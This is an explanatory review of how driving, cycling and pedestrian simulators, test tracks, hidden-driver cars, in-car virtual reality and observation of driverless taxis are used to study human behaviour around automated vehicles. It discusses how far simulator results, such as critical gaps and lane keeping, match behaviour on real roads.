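# Driving simulators in place of field trials: studying how people behave around automated vehicles, and how far the results can be trusted

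## What a driving simulator is and what it means for one to be valid

A driving simulator is a laboratory device in which a person drives, rides or walks through a computer-generated road scene that responds to what they do. Researchers have used simulators since the early 1960s to study ordinary driving, and more recently to study how people behave around automated vehicles (AVs), in which a computer steers, brakes and accelerates for at least part of a trip.

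In a fairly typical simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, a driver sits at a steering wheel and pedals in front of three large screens. The rig does not move. After several minutes on motorway and regional roads, she reaches a stop sign where her side road meets a main road. Cars pass in front of her at intervals of 3 to 10 seconds. About half of them are yellow, and the experimenters have shown her that yellow means automated. She lets a few cars go by, picks a gap and pulls out.

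For *Gap Acceptance Behavior at Priority Intersections in Mixed - Human Driven and Automated - Vehicle Traffic*, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022) collected 948 such choices from 95 drivers and used them to estimate the critical gap, the shortest gap that a driver would accept half of the time. When drivers pulled out in front of a yellow car, the critical gap averaged 6.15 seconds if the AVs on the route had kept a cautious 3.5 seconds behind the car ahead, and 6.86 seconds if they had kept only 1.5 seconds.

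Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency of Mixed Traffic*, then fed the drivers' choices into a computer model of a T-junction to forecast traffic. When recognisable, less cautious AVs made up three quarters of the main-road traffic, the median delay on the side road was 71.7 seconds longer than in a forecast that ignored how drivers adapt to AVs. A modest change in behaviour in the simulator had therefore made a large difference to the forecast. The researchers warned that people in real traffic might accept larger gaps, because the danger is real, or smaller ones, because they are in a hurry and nobody is watching, but could not say which. Whether a figure like 6.86 seconds holds outside the laboratory is a question about the simulator's validity, and the answer depends partly on what the simulator reproduces.

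### The parts of a simulator

Every simulator runs a loop many times a second. Sensors read the steering wheel and pedals. A vehicle model, a set of equations for the car's mass, engine, brakes and tyres, calculates where the car will be an instant later. A traffic program moves the other road users, and image computers redraw the view. The participant reacts to the new view, and the loop repeats.

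The University of Leeds runs one of the more elaborate simulators, and Solernou, Horrobin and colleagues (2025), in *The upgrade of an advanced driving simulator*, described rebuilding it on a budget of nearly £1 million. They cut down a Nissan Qashqai so that the driver's seat is at the centre of the platform. Motors push back on the steering wheel and brake pedal to imitate the resistance a driver would feel on the road. Six projectors show the scene on a cylindrical wall 4.8 metres across, and small monitors replace the wing mirrors. Separate programs handle the controls, vehicle model, traffic and graphics, and exchange messages over a network.

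Motion is the hardest part to reproduce. The Leeds cabin stands on six extending legs, mounted on a table that can slide 2.5 metres either way from its centre. A car braking from 50 km/h at 5 m/s² needs about 19 metres to stop, which is much further than the platform can move. Engineers therefore scale the movement down, and often tilt the cabin so that gravity supplies part of the missing force. Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues (2016) reported the settings for the carmaker Daimler's simulator, which slides along a 12.5-metre rail, in *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance*. With the car mounted across the rail, the simulator reproduced sideways motion at 70 per cent of its real size and forward motion at 18 per cent.

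The programmed traffic deserves as much attention as the hardware, because in most studies it includes the AV, which is whatever the experimenters program it to be. In the Delft experiment, AVs differed from human-driven cars in their target speed, their following distance and, in some drives, their yellow paint. The AVs aimed for exactly the speed limit, while the other cars' target speeds varied by up to 10 per cent either side of it. The team could not change how hard the AVs accelerated or how they changed lanes in the software. The results therefore apply to AVs of this description, which may not resemble the ones manufacturers eventually sell.

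### From desktop to projection room

The cheapest form is a desktop simulator, which has monitors on a table and a wheel and pedals made for video games. In *Beyond Basics*, Fernandes, Macedo and Bandeira (2023) used one with three screens to estimate exhaust emissions. In a fixed-base cabin, the participant sits in all or part of a real car, which stays still while the scene is projected around it. The Delft rig falls somewhere between the two. Moving-base cabins, like those at Leeds and Daimler, sit on a platform that moves them.

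A headset can replace the screens. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed the behaviour of 50 drivers who wore virtual-reality headsets while holding a physical steering wheel. Pedestrians can use walk-in projection rooms. The University of Leeds describes its own in *Highly Immersive Kinematic Experimental Research (HIKER) pedestrian lab*. It has a floor of 9 by 4 metres and glass walls lit from behind. The picture shifts as the pedestrian's head moves, so they can step off a virtual kerb without wearing a headset. Cyclists ride a bicycle on a stand, with sensors that turn pedalling and steering into movement through the scene.

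Papers often call a simulator low-, medium- or high-fidelity. *Empirical Research for Mixed Traffic Research*, by He, Zhou and colleagues, notes that no strict standard defines these terms, and the simulators it lists are labelled inconsistently. One team called its simulator low-fidelity, though it had three screens covering 175 degrees, a wheel, pedals and an adjustable seat. Another team, with much the same equipment and a view of only about 120 degrees, called its simulator medium-fidelity. It is better to judge a simulator by the field of view, cabin and motion system described in the methods section than by its label.

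### Three roles for the participant

The Delft participants drove an ordinary car near AVs. In other studies, the participant is a pedestrian or cyclist near an AV, or sits inside one. For *Optimizing urban road cross-section's design to accommodate safe autonomous vehicle-cyclist interactions* (2026), 50 people rode a bicycle simulator and rated how safe and comfortable they felt as the road layout and the share of AVs varied. For *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (2022), Peng, Merat, Romano and their co-authors put people in a moving-base simulator, let the computer drive in three different styles, and asked how comfortable and natural each one was.

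How much the level of automation matters depends on the person's role. The engineering body SAE International sorts vehicles into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). For an occupant, the middle levels matter most. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the person must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the person may look away but must resume driving when the car issues a take-over request. A Level 4 vehicle, such as a driverless taxi, doesn't need a person to take over within the area it is built for. Most experiments on taking back control concern Level 3, because a distracted person may suddenly have to drive at that level.

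Someone outside the vehicle cannot directly see its level of automation. A pedestrian can see how the car moves, whether it carries any marking, and whether anybody in the front seat is looking at them. Studies of the two outside roles therefore tend to vary how the AV drives and what it looks like.

### Why research on automated vehicles came to rely on simulators

For a long time there were few AVs to study. Even after public trials began, a researcher who fitted cars with cameras to record encounters with AVs would have collected little data, as He and colleagues note. AVs have since become more common, and Broaddus and colleagues cite 400,000 trips a week by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, in six American metropolitan areas. Yet according to *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), research on drivers who meet AVs still comes mostly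 from simulators, presumably because such encounters are risky and complicated to arrange with real vehicles. Research on pedestrians and cyclists uses both simulated and real settings.

In the headset experiment, participants approached a four-way junction with yield signs, and the AV matched its speed to theirs so that both cars arrived at about the same time. One version of the AV always gave way. Another never did, even when the participant had right of way. The third decided using a neural network that the researchers had trained on encounters between human drivers. Testing the second version on a public street would mean sending a real car into the path of 50 people who were entitled to go first. Researchers can avoid some of this risk by using a test track, or an ordinary car with a hidden driver so that it appears to drive itself, but they lose some realism or control.

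Simulators also let researchers study traffic that does not exist yet. In the Delft scenarios with AVs, half of the cars were automated, a mix that no city has. This is probably the best reason to use a simulator, but it also means that researchers cannot check the results against a real street with the same traffic.

### Physical fidelity and behavioural validity

Physical fidelity is how closely the simulator's picture, sound, motion and controls match a real vehicle's. Engineers can measure it without participants. In *Headway performance in the University of Twente driving simulator*, Stam (2013) found that a virtual car ahead appeared on average 32.2 per cent smaller than a real one at the same distance. At 30 metres, it would look as small as a real car about 44 metres away.

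Behavioural validity is how closely people's behaviour in the simulator matches their behaviour on the road. It has to be measured by testing people, because the size of a physical error does not by itself determine how much their behaviour changes. Suppose a driver keeps a time headway of 2.0 seconds on the road, meaning that her car passes a lamp post 2.0 seconds after the car ahead. If she judged distance by apparent size alone, she would follow the shrunken car at Twente at about 1.4 seconds. But she might correct for the error by watching the speedometer or the lane markings, and then her headway would not change.

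A more lifelike simulator does not necessarily produce more lifelike driving. Klüver and colleagues found moving-base simulators preferable to fixed ones in their own tests, but they also collected several results in which added realism did not help. Drivers performed better when the platform reproduced 60 to 70 per cent of the sideways motion than when it reproduced all of it, and in another experiment participants judged the reduced motion more realistic. A sharper display did not improve driving. Blana (1996), in *Driving Simulator Validation Studies*, used the term face validity for how real a simulator seems to the people who drive it or pay for it, and warned against accepting it in place of measured validity. Her example was the simulator at VTI, the Swedish road research institute, where greater face validity had not necessarily brought drivers' behaviour closer to their behaviour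 on the road.

There is a reasonable case, though, that a simulator must be physically valid to be behaviourally valid. *Bicycling dynamics in bicycling simulators* takes this view in its work on OpenBikeSim, because a bicycle that leans or steers wrongly gives the rider conflicting signals and can make them ill. Blana also called physical validity a necessary condition. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a task depends only on particular cues. A simulator that gets those cues wrong will distort behaviour even if its scenery looks realistic, but cues the task does not use can be crude. *The validity of a low cost simulator*, a paper on testing how in-car information systems affect drivers, treats the issue as one of perception, asking whether drivers get what they need from sight, sound and bodily sensation to judge distance, speed and acceleration.

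### Absolute and relative validity

According to Blana, early simulator studies dealt only with how closely the simulator matched the vehicle. Around 1970, Mudd and McCormick separated that from how closely drivers' behaviour in the two matched. The distinction most used today comes from Blaauw's *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car* (1982). He had experienced and inexperienced drivers follow a straight road, both in a fixed-base simulator at the Dutch research institute TNO and in a real car fitted with measuring equipment, and he varied how accurately they had to drive. He asked whether the two settings gave the same values, and also whether they gave the same differences between conditions.

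A measure has absolute validity if it takes the same value in the simulator as on the road, within a stated margin. It has relative validity if a change in conditions shifts it in the same direction, and by a similar amount, in both places. A measure can have one kind of validity without the other, as some invented critical gaps show, with half a second as the margin.

| | Before a human-driven car | Before an AV | Change |
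|---|---|---|---|
| Real road | 6.4 s | 5.9 s | −0.5 s |
| Simulator A | 6.5 s | 6.0 s | −0.5 s |
| Simulator B | 7.6 s | 7.1 s | −0.5 s |
| Simulator C | 7.6 s | 7.5 s | −0.1 s |
| Simulator D | 6.1 s | 6.3 s | +0.2 s |

Simulator A has both kinds of validity. B makes everyone more than a second too cautious but reproduces the effect of the AV exactly, so it has only relative validity. D passes the test for absolute validity, because both of its values are within half a second of the road's, but it shows the effect of the AV backwards. This can happen because the half-second margin is wider than the effect under study, which makes the test of little use here.

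Researchers disagree about whether C counts as relatively valid. Blaauw's original definition required only differences in the same order and direction, which C has. Later authors added that the size must match, and C fails that test. Klüver and colleagues took this stricter view, requiring numerically identical differences. A claim of relative validity can therefore mean anything from an effect in the right direction to an effect of the same size. Absolute validity can also be defined loosely. Fernandes and colleagues define it as the absence of a statistical difference between simulator and road, which is easier to achieve with fewer drivers.

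In Blaauw's experiment, speed control had good absolute and relative validity. Lane keeping had only relative validity, which Blaauw attributed to the lack of any sensation of sideways movement in the stationary cabin. In *Driving simulator validity*, Kaptein, Theeuwes and van der Horst (1996) reviewed studies from TNO and elsewhere and also found that validity varied by measure. Mid-level simulators generally gave absolute validity for route choice and relative validity for speed and lane keeping. Validity applies to a measure taken in a given task on a given simulator, so the claim that a laboratory "has a validated simulator" means little unless it specifies the measure and task.

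How much validity a study needs depends on how its results will be used. Most experiments compare conditions, and for those relative validity is usually enough. Klüver and colleagues say absolute validity is needed for take-over times and for the thresholds at which a driver-assistance system should step in. Mullen, Charlton and colleagues concluded in *Simulator Validity* (2011) that researchers will generally have to measure on the road when absolute values matter. The Delft work includes both relative and absolute claims. The finding that drivers leave more room in front of pushy AVs than in front of cautious ones requires only that the difference carry over to real roads. For the forecast of 71.7 extra seconds, the gap sizes themselves must be accurate. Queues on a side road grow disproportionately as the road nears its capacity, so an error of half a second in every driver's critical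 gap could change the forecast substantially.

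## Choosing between a simulator, a test track and the public road

A researcher could check the Delft finding that drivers leave more room in front of pushy AVs than in front of cautious ones by running another simulator experiment. She could also build the junction on a test track, send out a car with a hidden driver, put a headset on somebody in a moving car, or film a street where driverless taxis already run. *Methodological Framework for Modelling and Empirical Approaches* (Figalova, Jokhio and colleagues, 2021) places the main methods along a line on which the researcher has less control as the method gets closer to everyday traffic. The line runs from the simulator, where the researcher decides almost everything that happens, to naturalistic data, which are recordings of ordinary traffic in which nobody has a task from a researcher.

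The line is a good first guide, but it leaves out cost and whether participants believe the car is driving itself. Some studies in real cars are less convincing in this second respect than one might expect.

### Simulators and test tracks

In a simulator, every participant can meet the same car at the same distance and speed, and nobody gets hurt if they misjudge a gap. Once a laboratory has bought its equipment, whether a gaming wheel or a rebuild like the one at Leeds, adding a scenario takes mostly programming time. Simulators also suit studies of people who are drunk, exhausted or about to crash, which Figalova and colleagues consider unsuitable for the public road. The main source of error is that participants know they are in no danger, however good the equipment. Simulated traffic is also tidier than real traffic, because somebody has to program all of it.

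A test track is a closed road, anything from one junction to a small mock town, where researchers stage traffic scenes with real vehicles. Participants feel real braking and judge real distances, which avoids distortions like the shrunken cars at Twente. The researcher still controls when each road user arrives. But repeating the Delft experiment would require a stream of real cars passing at set gaps for every participant, and human drivers cannot hold those gaps as exactly as software can. Perhaps for this reason, the tracks in published studies tend to be simple. Figalova and colleagues point out that most are either a single junction without signals or a continuous loop.

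Test tracks provide the real motion and distances that simulators lack, and they are safe enough for some experiments that would be reckless in traffic. Kundinger and colleagues (2020) used one to compare how sleepy people became while driving manually and while supervising a Level 2 car, and found them drowsier when supervising. When a collision is possible, though, researchers replace the other road user with a dummy or a balloon car, so participants face only part of the danger and may not react as they would to a real person or an occupied car.

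### A hidden driver in real traffic

In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person drives a real car on the road so that it appears to drive itself. The method is named after the wizard in the story, who works machinery from behind a curtain. It requires a modified car and a good driver but no working AV, and the surrounding traffic is real.

Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues ran a Dutch experiment to find out what a driving examiner should expect from a person using a Level 3 system in a traffic jam (*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, 2026). The participants were ten professional assessors who train new examiners at CBR, the Dutch driving-test authority. The analysis covers the eight whose sound recordings were usable.

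The car was a Renault Espace. A professional driver sat in front, with a partition behind him that held a television. The assessor sat in the rear left seat, facing a dummy steering wheel and pedals that moved with the real ones. The television showed a live picture from a camera on the windscreen, and two small monitors served as wing mirrors. The assessor could see the actual traffic through the side windows.

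Each session then went like this:

1. The team looked for congestion on Google Maps and drove towards it, while the assessor practised with the controls.
2. When the car slowed to 60 km/h or less in a jam, an experimenter in the back seat used a concealed keyboard to turn a tablet purple, which meant that the automation was ready.
3. If the assessor wanted it, they pressed two buttons on the dummy wheel. The tablet turned blue, and from then on they could take their hands, feet and eyes off the driving.
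4. A copy of the display told the hidden driver to imitate the automation. He kept to the centre of the lane, left a suitable distance and stayed below 60 km/h even if the traffic around him sped up.
5. The experimenter issued take-over requests, orange for a routine one and red for an urgent one, each with a sound. Triggers included a tunnel, roadworks, a motorcycle or a gap of more than five seconds to the car ahead. Some requests came at random.
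6. The assessor pressed the buttons again to take over. The tablet turned white, and the hidden driver went back to driving normally.

The assessors thought aloud throughout their sessions, which averaged 73 minutes. They received 54 orange and 34 red requests, and took over another 43 times without any request.

The researchers used a language model to sort the transcripts into themes, and ran the same prompt through other models as a check, with broadly similar results. The assessors rarely stopped paying attention. They kept checking their mirrors while the automation was running, and did so again at every request. When they could not see a reason for a request, they looked for one, and some wondered what they had missed. They often took over because the car was leaving a large gap and they thought this annoyed the drivers behind. In effect, they treated a Level 3 system as Level 2, watching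 the road even though they did not have to.

An examining authority can learn from this what experts consider good practice. It is weak evidence about ordinary drivers, and the researchers do not claim otherwise. One assessor attributed his alertness to his profession, and another thought that ordinary drivers would check their mirrors less. Having to talk about the traffic for an hour probably also kept the assessors attentive. By contrast, Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues (2024) in which newcomers to Level 2 cars did more things unrelated to driving, and worried less about it, as they gained experience.

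Although the car was in a real jam, the realism of the set-up was also limited in two ways. The assessors knew about the arrangement, because a form had told them that they would sit at a simulated driver's station in a Wizard of Oz vehicle. They also could not steer. Pressing the buttons changed the colour of a screen and the instructions to the man in front, who did all the driving the whole time. Even a desktop simulator lets participants steer a virtual car. The Dutch set-up can record when somebody decides to take over and where they look, but not how well they drive afterwards, which many simulator studies of take-overs measure.

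Experimental control also suffered. Four experimenters ran the sessions, and they used their discretion differently. One often issued routine requests. Two others more often let an awkward situation develop, such as a growing gap ahead, and their participants took over unprompted much more often. The figure of 43 therefore depends partly on which experimenter ran each session. The search for congestion also took the car onto roads with traffic lights, where a real system of this kind would not operate.

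These weaknesses matter less for other roles. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (Ma, Gomez and colleagues, 2025), 16 blind and low-vision people rode in small groups in an eight-seat Kia whose driver did not speak to them. Simulators rely heavily on pictures and leave out much of the sound and movement that these passengers depend on. Being unable to steer was not a drawback, since passengers in a driverless taxi cannot steer either.

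Hidden drivers can also fool people outside the car, both on a test track and on a street. In an experiment by Habibovic and colleagues (2018), the real driver sat in the passenger seat while somebody else sat behind a dummy steering wheel. Pedestrians waiting to cross learned to read a light display on the windscreen, and felt calmer when the car had one. Pedestrians see such a car only briefly and from a distance, so the illusion is easier to maintain for them than for somebody who spends an hour inside.

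### Virtual reality in a moving car

Researchers who use a hidden driver to imitate an automated car cannot stage dangerous events, such as a child running into the road. Some instead give the person in the car a headset that shows a virtual version of the event while the car is really moving.

*PORTOBELLO* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that adds virtual pedestrians to a real street. The team drove a laser scanner around a 0.9-mile loop of Roosevelt Island in New York to make a three-dimensional map, then placed virtual pedestrians at chosen crossings on it. During the experiment, the system matched readings from a scanner on the car's roof to the map, which located the car to within 0.2 metres. When the car reached an invisible trigger line, a virtual pedestrian started walking. The participant, in the front passenger seat, saw live video of the street with the pedestrian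 added. Because the map and events were digital, the team could run the same study in a stationary car in front of projector screens.

Thirty-two people took part in both settings, half of them starting in the laboratory. The car stopped at every crossing. If a virtual pedestrian was near, the participant received a phone prompt asking whether it was safe to go, and pressed a button to proceed. Fifteen people waited properly every time in both settings. Fourteen made different decisions in their second session than in their first.

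That second number doesn't isolate the difference between laboratory and road. Some participants may have changed their minds because they had seen the scenes before. The timing also differed on the road, where the car and the pedestrian did not always reach the crossing together as planned, because the researcher driving had to deal with other cars, real pedestrians and the island's geese. Bu and colleagues attribute some of the changed decisions to timing.

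At the first crossing where a pedestrian stepped out, 11 participants told the car to go too early, and the car hit six virtual pedestrians. One participant ran over the same pedestrian in both settings. Real motion evidently does not make people take a virtual pedestrian seriously. However, several participants said that their decisions mattered more on the road, and they turned their heads more naturally there.

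The headset was heavy, its picture shook on bumps, and pedestrians appeared suddenly at 45 metres because the system did not draw them any further away. In trial runs the sound of the pedals and steering revealed the driver, so the team stopped trying to hide him, told participants about him and asked them to imagine the car was an AV. One participant admitted forgetting to do so when rating how far to trust the car, so some of the trust scores may reflect trust in the researcher's driving.

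*On-road virtual reality autonomous vehicle (VRAV) simulator*, by Zou, O'Hern and colleagues (2021), takes the idea further by replacing the participant's whole view. Participants wore a headset that showed a computer-generated copy of a one-kilometre road beside Monash University in Australia, including its speed humps, while a driver behind a partition drove them along the real road. Twenty-eight people tried this and three alternatives, and filled in questionnaires after each.

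| Set-up | Sense of physical space (out of 5) | Simulator sickness (out of 78.5) | Realism (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving car, no headset | 3.90 | 4.1 | not asked |
| Moving car, headset | 3.63 | 9.8 | 7.29 |
| Laboratory, headset | 3.49 | 14.5 | 7.46 |
| Laboratory, three monitors | 2.76 | 5.9 | 4.96 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that their system, a headset worn in a moving car, is more realistic than a conventional simulator, and the scores support this. But the stationary headset scored just as well for realism, so most of the gain seems to have come from the headset and not from the moving car. Motion may have reduced sickness, but the scores varied too widely between people to be sure. Participants heard real cars and rain that were missing from the virtual scene, and they had no steering wheel because one would have covered the airbag. All of the results are ratings, so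 they concern face validity, and the study did not compare driving or crossing behaviour.

In-car virtual reality therefore falls between simulators and road trials, and has some of the drawbacks of both. Ebel, Miazga and colleagues (2026) observe in *MRDRIVE* that it still needs a car, a driver and a suitable road. Their own system is used indoors. The participant sits in a physical cabin and sees its real controls through the headset, with a virtual road outside, but feels no motion. For now, the strongest reason to use a headset in a moving car is to study a question that depends on both real motion and a staged event, such as whether a passenger who is reading notices a pedestrian when the car brakes.

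### Watching driverless taxis

In some cities, researchers can now watch people meet real AVs. Waymo's service was open to the public in 14 American cities by 2 September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Las Vegas followed within two weeks (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*). In late October the company was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

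Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Outside the United States, the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报*, a news report on Baidu's results (杨, 2026). The city count appears to include places where the company is only testing, such as London.

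*4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo vehicles in the San Francisco area but only dozens in Denver. Where the cars are common, a researcher can film a junction and compare the gaps that drivers accept in front of a Waymo and in front of ordinary cars. She can also measure how closely people follow a Waymo, or how often pedestrians step out in front of one, and return a year later to see what has changed. The drivers face the danger and hurry that the Delft simulator lacked, and they don't know that anyone is studying them.

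Following particular drivers is much more expensive than filming a junction. In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit cameras and sensors to volunteers' own cars, and the volunteers then drive as usual for months. Figalova and colleagues report that the European project UDRIVE put five to eight cameras in each vehicle, paid each participant €800, and cost more than €10.6 million in total.

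Observation has a different problem, because the researcher cannot choose which road users meet which vehicles. Suppose the film shows drivers leaving smaller gaps in front of Waymos. They may be reacting to the sensors on the roof, the car's cautious driving, or the absence of anybody inside. In California, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's third-quarter miles had no rider aboard. The Delft team could separate the effects of appearance and driving style by painting some of the AVs yellow and leaving others unmarked. Researchers observing a company's taxi fleet cannot repaint its cars or make half of them ignore the right of way.

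Serious conflicts are too rare to wait for. Hubbard reports 201 collisions in 33.3 million miles in California that quarter, counting any contact, however minor. That is about one every 166,000 miles. At that rate, a camera covering a tenth of a mile of street, with 1,000 Waymos passing each day, would record one collision every four and a half years. Near misses are more common, but they are hard to compare because speeds, distances and weather differ each time.

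Researchers also cannot film a vehicle or a traffic mix that does not exist yet. Driverless taxis cannot be used to study take-over requests. Studying them on the road requires Level 3 cars, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that several manufacturers have recently paused their Level 3 systems. Researchers will therefore keep using hidden drivers and simulators to study these requests.

### Matching the question to the method

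Both Figalova and colleagues and Bu and colleagues suggest starting in the laboratory and moving towards the road as the question becomes clearer. That order is sensible for comparing two designs, but probably the wrong way round for measuring how often people take risks. A third of the Portobello participants sent the car forward too early at one crossing, but this doesn't show that a third of taxi passengers would do the same with a real person in front of the car. To measure risk-taking, it is better to find out first what people do on the street, and then recreate it in a simulator to learn why.

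Reaction times are the hardest measure to choose a setting for. Researchers have to stage a sudden event, which favours the simulator, but in some studies people took back control from the automation faster on the road than in simulators, so times measured in a simulator need checking in a real car.

| Question | Where to start | Why | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two designs works better? | Simulator, then a test track or hidden-driver car for the better design | Every participant can meet both designs in the same situation | The difference may be larger or smaller on the road |
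| How quickly do people react to a sudden event? | Simulator, with a milder version on a test track | The researcher can time the event exactly and nobody gets hurt | Participants may expect something to happen, and the times may not match those on the road |
| How often do people take risks around AVs? | Observation of real AVs in traffic | People face real consequences and do not know about the study | It covers only existing vehicles, and the reasons remain unclear |
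| How does behaviour change over months? | Naturalistic data from the same drivers, or repeated filming of the same places | Most experiments last a few hours at most | It is slow and often expensive, and the vehicles and streets change too |
| What will happen when many more cars are automated? | Simulator, with the results fed into a traffic model | No street yet has the traffic in question | Researchers can check only parts of the forecast, such as the gaps people accept today |

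## Why people behave differently in a simulator, and what reduces it

Participants in a driving simulator have a narrower, less detailed view than on a real road, feel little or no movement, and may start to feel sick. They also know that they can't get hurt and that researchers are recording what they do. These differences can change how they drive, sometimes in opposite directions. Reducing one problem can also make another worse. For example, a longer drive makes it harder for participants to guess what the experiment is about, but gives them more time to become sick.

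### Misjudged speed and distance

Drivers judge speed largely from how the scene streams past them. The sense of moving comes mainly from the edges of the visual field (de Winkel, Talsma and Happee, 2022, *A meta-analysis of simulator sickness as a function of simulator fidelity*), and a narrow screen cuts those edges off. Sound also affects how fast a car seems to be going. *A perspective review on the role of engine sound in speed perception* describes an experiment in which people watched pairs of filmed drives and judged which was faster. They thought the car was going more slowly when the sound inside it was 5 decibels quieter.

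Studies disagree on whether people drive faster in simulators, though one would expect them to in a quiet simulator with a small screen, because drivers who feel slower than they are tend to speed up. Knapper, Christoph and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed*, tabulated 16 earlier comparisons of speed-related measures. In some, people drove faster in the simulator, and in others more slowly. Only one clearly showed absolute validity and two more did so in part, but 11 showed relative validity. Similarly, Knapper and colleagues' own 16 drivers drove at different speeds in the simulator and on the road, but distraction changed their speed in the same direction in both.

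How closely simulator speeds match real ones depends on the road. In Bella (2008), one of the tabulated studies, they matched on nine demanding stretches but not on two easy ones. A sharp bend probably limits all drivers to similar speeds, whereas on an open road they have to choose a speed, and a simulator gives them less information to base it on. No single correction factor will therefore convert simulator speeds into road speeds.

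How wide the view needs to be depends on the task. Among the experiments that Klüver and colleagues reviewed, one found that 40 to 60 degrees was enough for judging speed. Another found that widening the view from 50 to 120 degrees made drivers' lane keeping more realistic but not their speed. Junctions need a wider view because drivers have to look left and right. In *Adaptation to simulator sickness in older drivers following multiple sessions*, Mackrous, Lavallière and Teasdale (2014) excluded turns at junctions because their projector covered only 40 degrees. A larger image is not always better, since people in *An investigation of perceived vehicle speed from a driver's perspective* underestimated speed more from life-size images than from smaller ones.

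Low resolution causes the most trouble when the driver has to judge a distant car. One of the Daimler simulators spreads 1,920 pixels across 82 degrees, or about 23 pixels per degree, while de Winkel and colleagues put the limit of human eyesight at about 128. At 23 pixels per degree, a car 1.8 metres wide and 150 metres away is 16 pixels across. If it is approaching at 50 km/h, it grows by fewer than two pixels in the next second, and a driver waiting to pull out in front of it has to judge its speed from that growth. For a gap-acceptance study, it makes sense to spend money on a sharper display, or to use slower traffic so that people decide at closer range.

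The lack of motion in a fixed-base simulator shows most clearly in braking. On the road, a driver feels the car slow down and adjusts her foot to match. Mackrous and colleagues summarise several studies in which drivers in fixed-base simulators braked earlier than on the road, then released the pedal and pressed it again. In a real car, they had slowed at a steady rate. Drivers in a fixed-base simulator also braked harder at their peak than drivers in a moving-base one, and stopped further from the target. Two or three separate dips in speed before a stop line are therefore a warning sign that the lack of motion is affecting how a driver brakes.

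People can partly adapt to a simulator's errors. Markkula, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Using Driver Control Models to Understand and Evaluate Behavioral Validity*, describe the driver's brain as adjusting the link between what she senses and what she does until the car behaves as she wants. If the errors are small, her driving looks normal. If they are larger, she may have to steer more to keep the same path, and beyond that the path itself changes. A researcher who records only the car's position would miss the extra steering, so steering and pedal movements are worth analysing too, particularly if the participant has a second task.

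### Five simulators and a real autobahn

Klüver and colleagues gave people such a second task in a real car and in five simulators at Daimler. They divided 310 people, mostly employees and about 50 years old on average, into six groups, one for each setting. Everyone followed a black Mercedes at 90 km/h along a motorway and tried to stay 50 metres behind it. During the roughly 35-minute drive, they carried out 20 small tasks, such as tuning a radio, calling a contact and entering an address.

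Two of the five "simulators" were the same moving-base machine, with the car mounted either across its rail or along it. The other three did not move. Klüver and colleagues measured how much people's lane position and time headway varied (as standard deviations) and how long each task took. They reported the results as logarithms, which convert to these typical values:

| Setting | Variation in lane position | Variation in headway | Time per task |
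|---|---|---|---|
| Real car on the autobahn | 16 cm | 0.12 s | 27 s |
| Moving base, car across the rail | 14 cm | 0.18 s | 29 s |
| Moving base, car along the rail | 17 cm | 0.18 s | 30 s |
| Fixed base, whole car, 220-degree view | 20 cm | 0.23 s | 30 s |
| Fixed base, whole car, 82-degree view | 23 cm | 0.26 s | 32 s |
| Fixed base, seat and dashboard, 83-degree view | 21 cm | 0.22 s | 32 s |

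People kept their lane about as well in the simulator as on the road when the cabin moved, but wandered 30 to 44 per cent more when it didn't. The likely reason is that drivers kept looking down at the information system. In a moving cabin they could still feel the car drift, but in a fixed one they couldn't detect it until they looked up. The same would presumably apply to somebody who has been reading in an automated car and suddenly has to steer it.

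The other differences in equipment mattered less. The two fixed-base simulators with a whole car differed only in their view, and people drove slightly more realistically in the one with the wider view. Using a whole car instead of a seat and dashboard did not make driving more realistic. Harder tasks disturbed people's driving more than easy ones, and the gap was roughly the same in all five simulators as on the road, so Klüver and colleagues concluded that every simulator had relative validity.

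Headway varied too much in all the simulators, but motion may not be the whole explanation. The programmed cars in the simulators never cut in, whereas other cars on the autobahn could. People followed more closely on the autobahn, perhaps to prevent this, and following closely tends to make headway steadier.

In the fixed-base simulators, older participants (about 55) drove less steadily than younger ones (about 46), and older women had the most difficulty. Age and sex made little difference on the road or in the moving cabin, so a researcher who compared age groups only in a fixed-base simulator could easily mistake a problem with the equipment for a decline in driving ability. Lane keeping in the two fixed-base simulators with a whole car improved between the first task and the last. People were evidently still learning after the practice drive of about five minutes, so Klüver and colleagues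 recommend more training for fixed-base simulators, though they saw no need for it in the moving cabin.

The comparison is limited because different people drove in each setting, and those on the road had a driving instructor beside them. The advantage of motion may also be smaller when people keep their eyes on the road. In an earlier study by Reed and Green, drivers of different ages and sexes performed similarly in a fixed-base simulator as long as they had no second task.

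### Sickness, and who is left at the end

After the drive, the Daimler participants rated 16 symptoms such as nausea and eye strain on the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire, which gives a total between 0 and about 236. The simulator groups averaged 13 to 24, and the road group 6. People with higher scores varied their headway more and took longer over the tasks, but kept their lane just as well. It is not clear whether feeling ill worsened their driving or jerky driving made them ill. Klüver and colleagues recommend including the sickness score when analysing driving performance. The scores did not differ substantially between simulators, so less sickness does not seem to explain the moving cabin's advantage.

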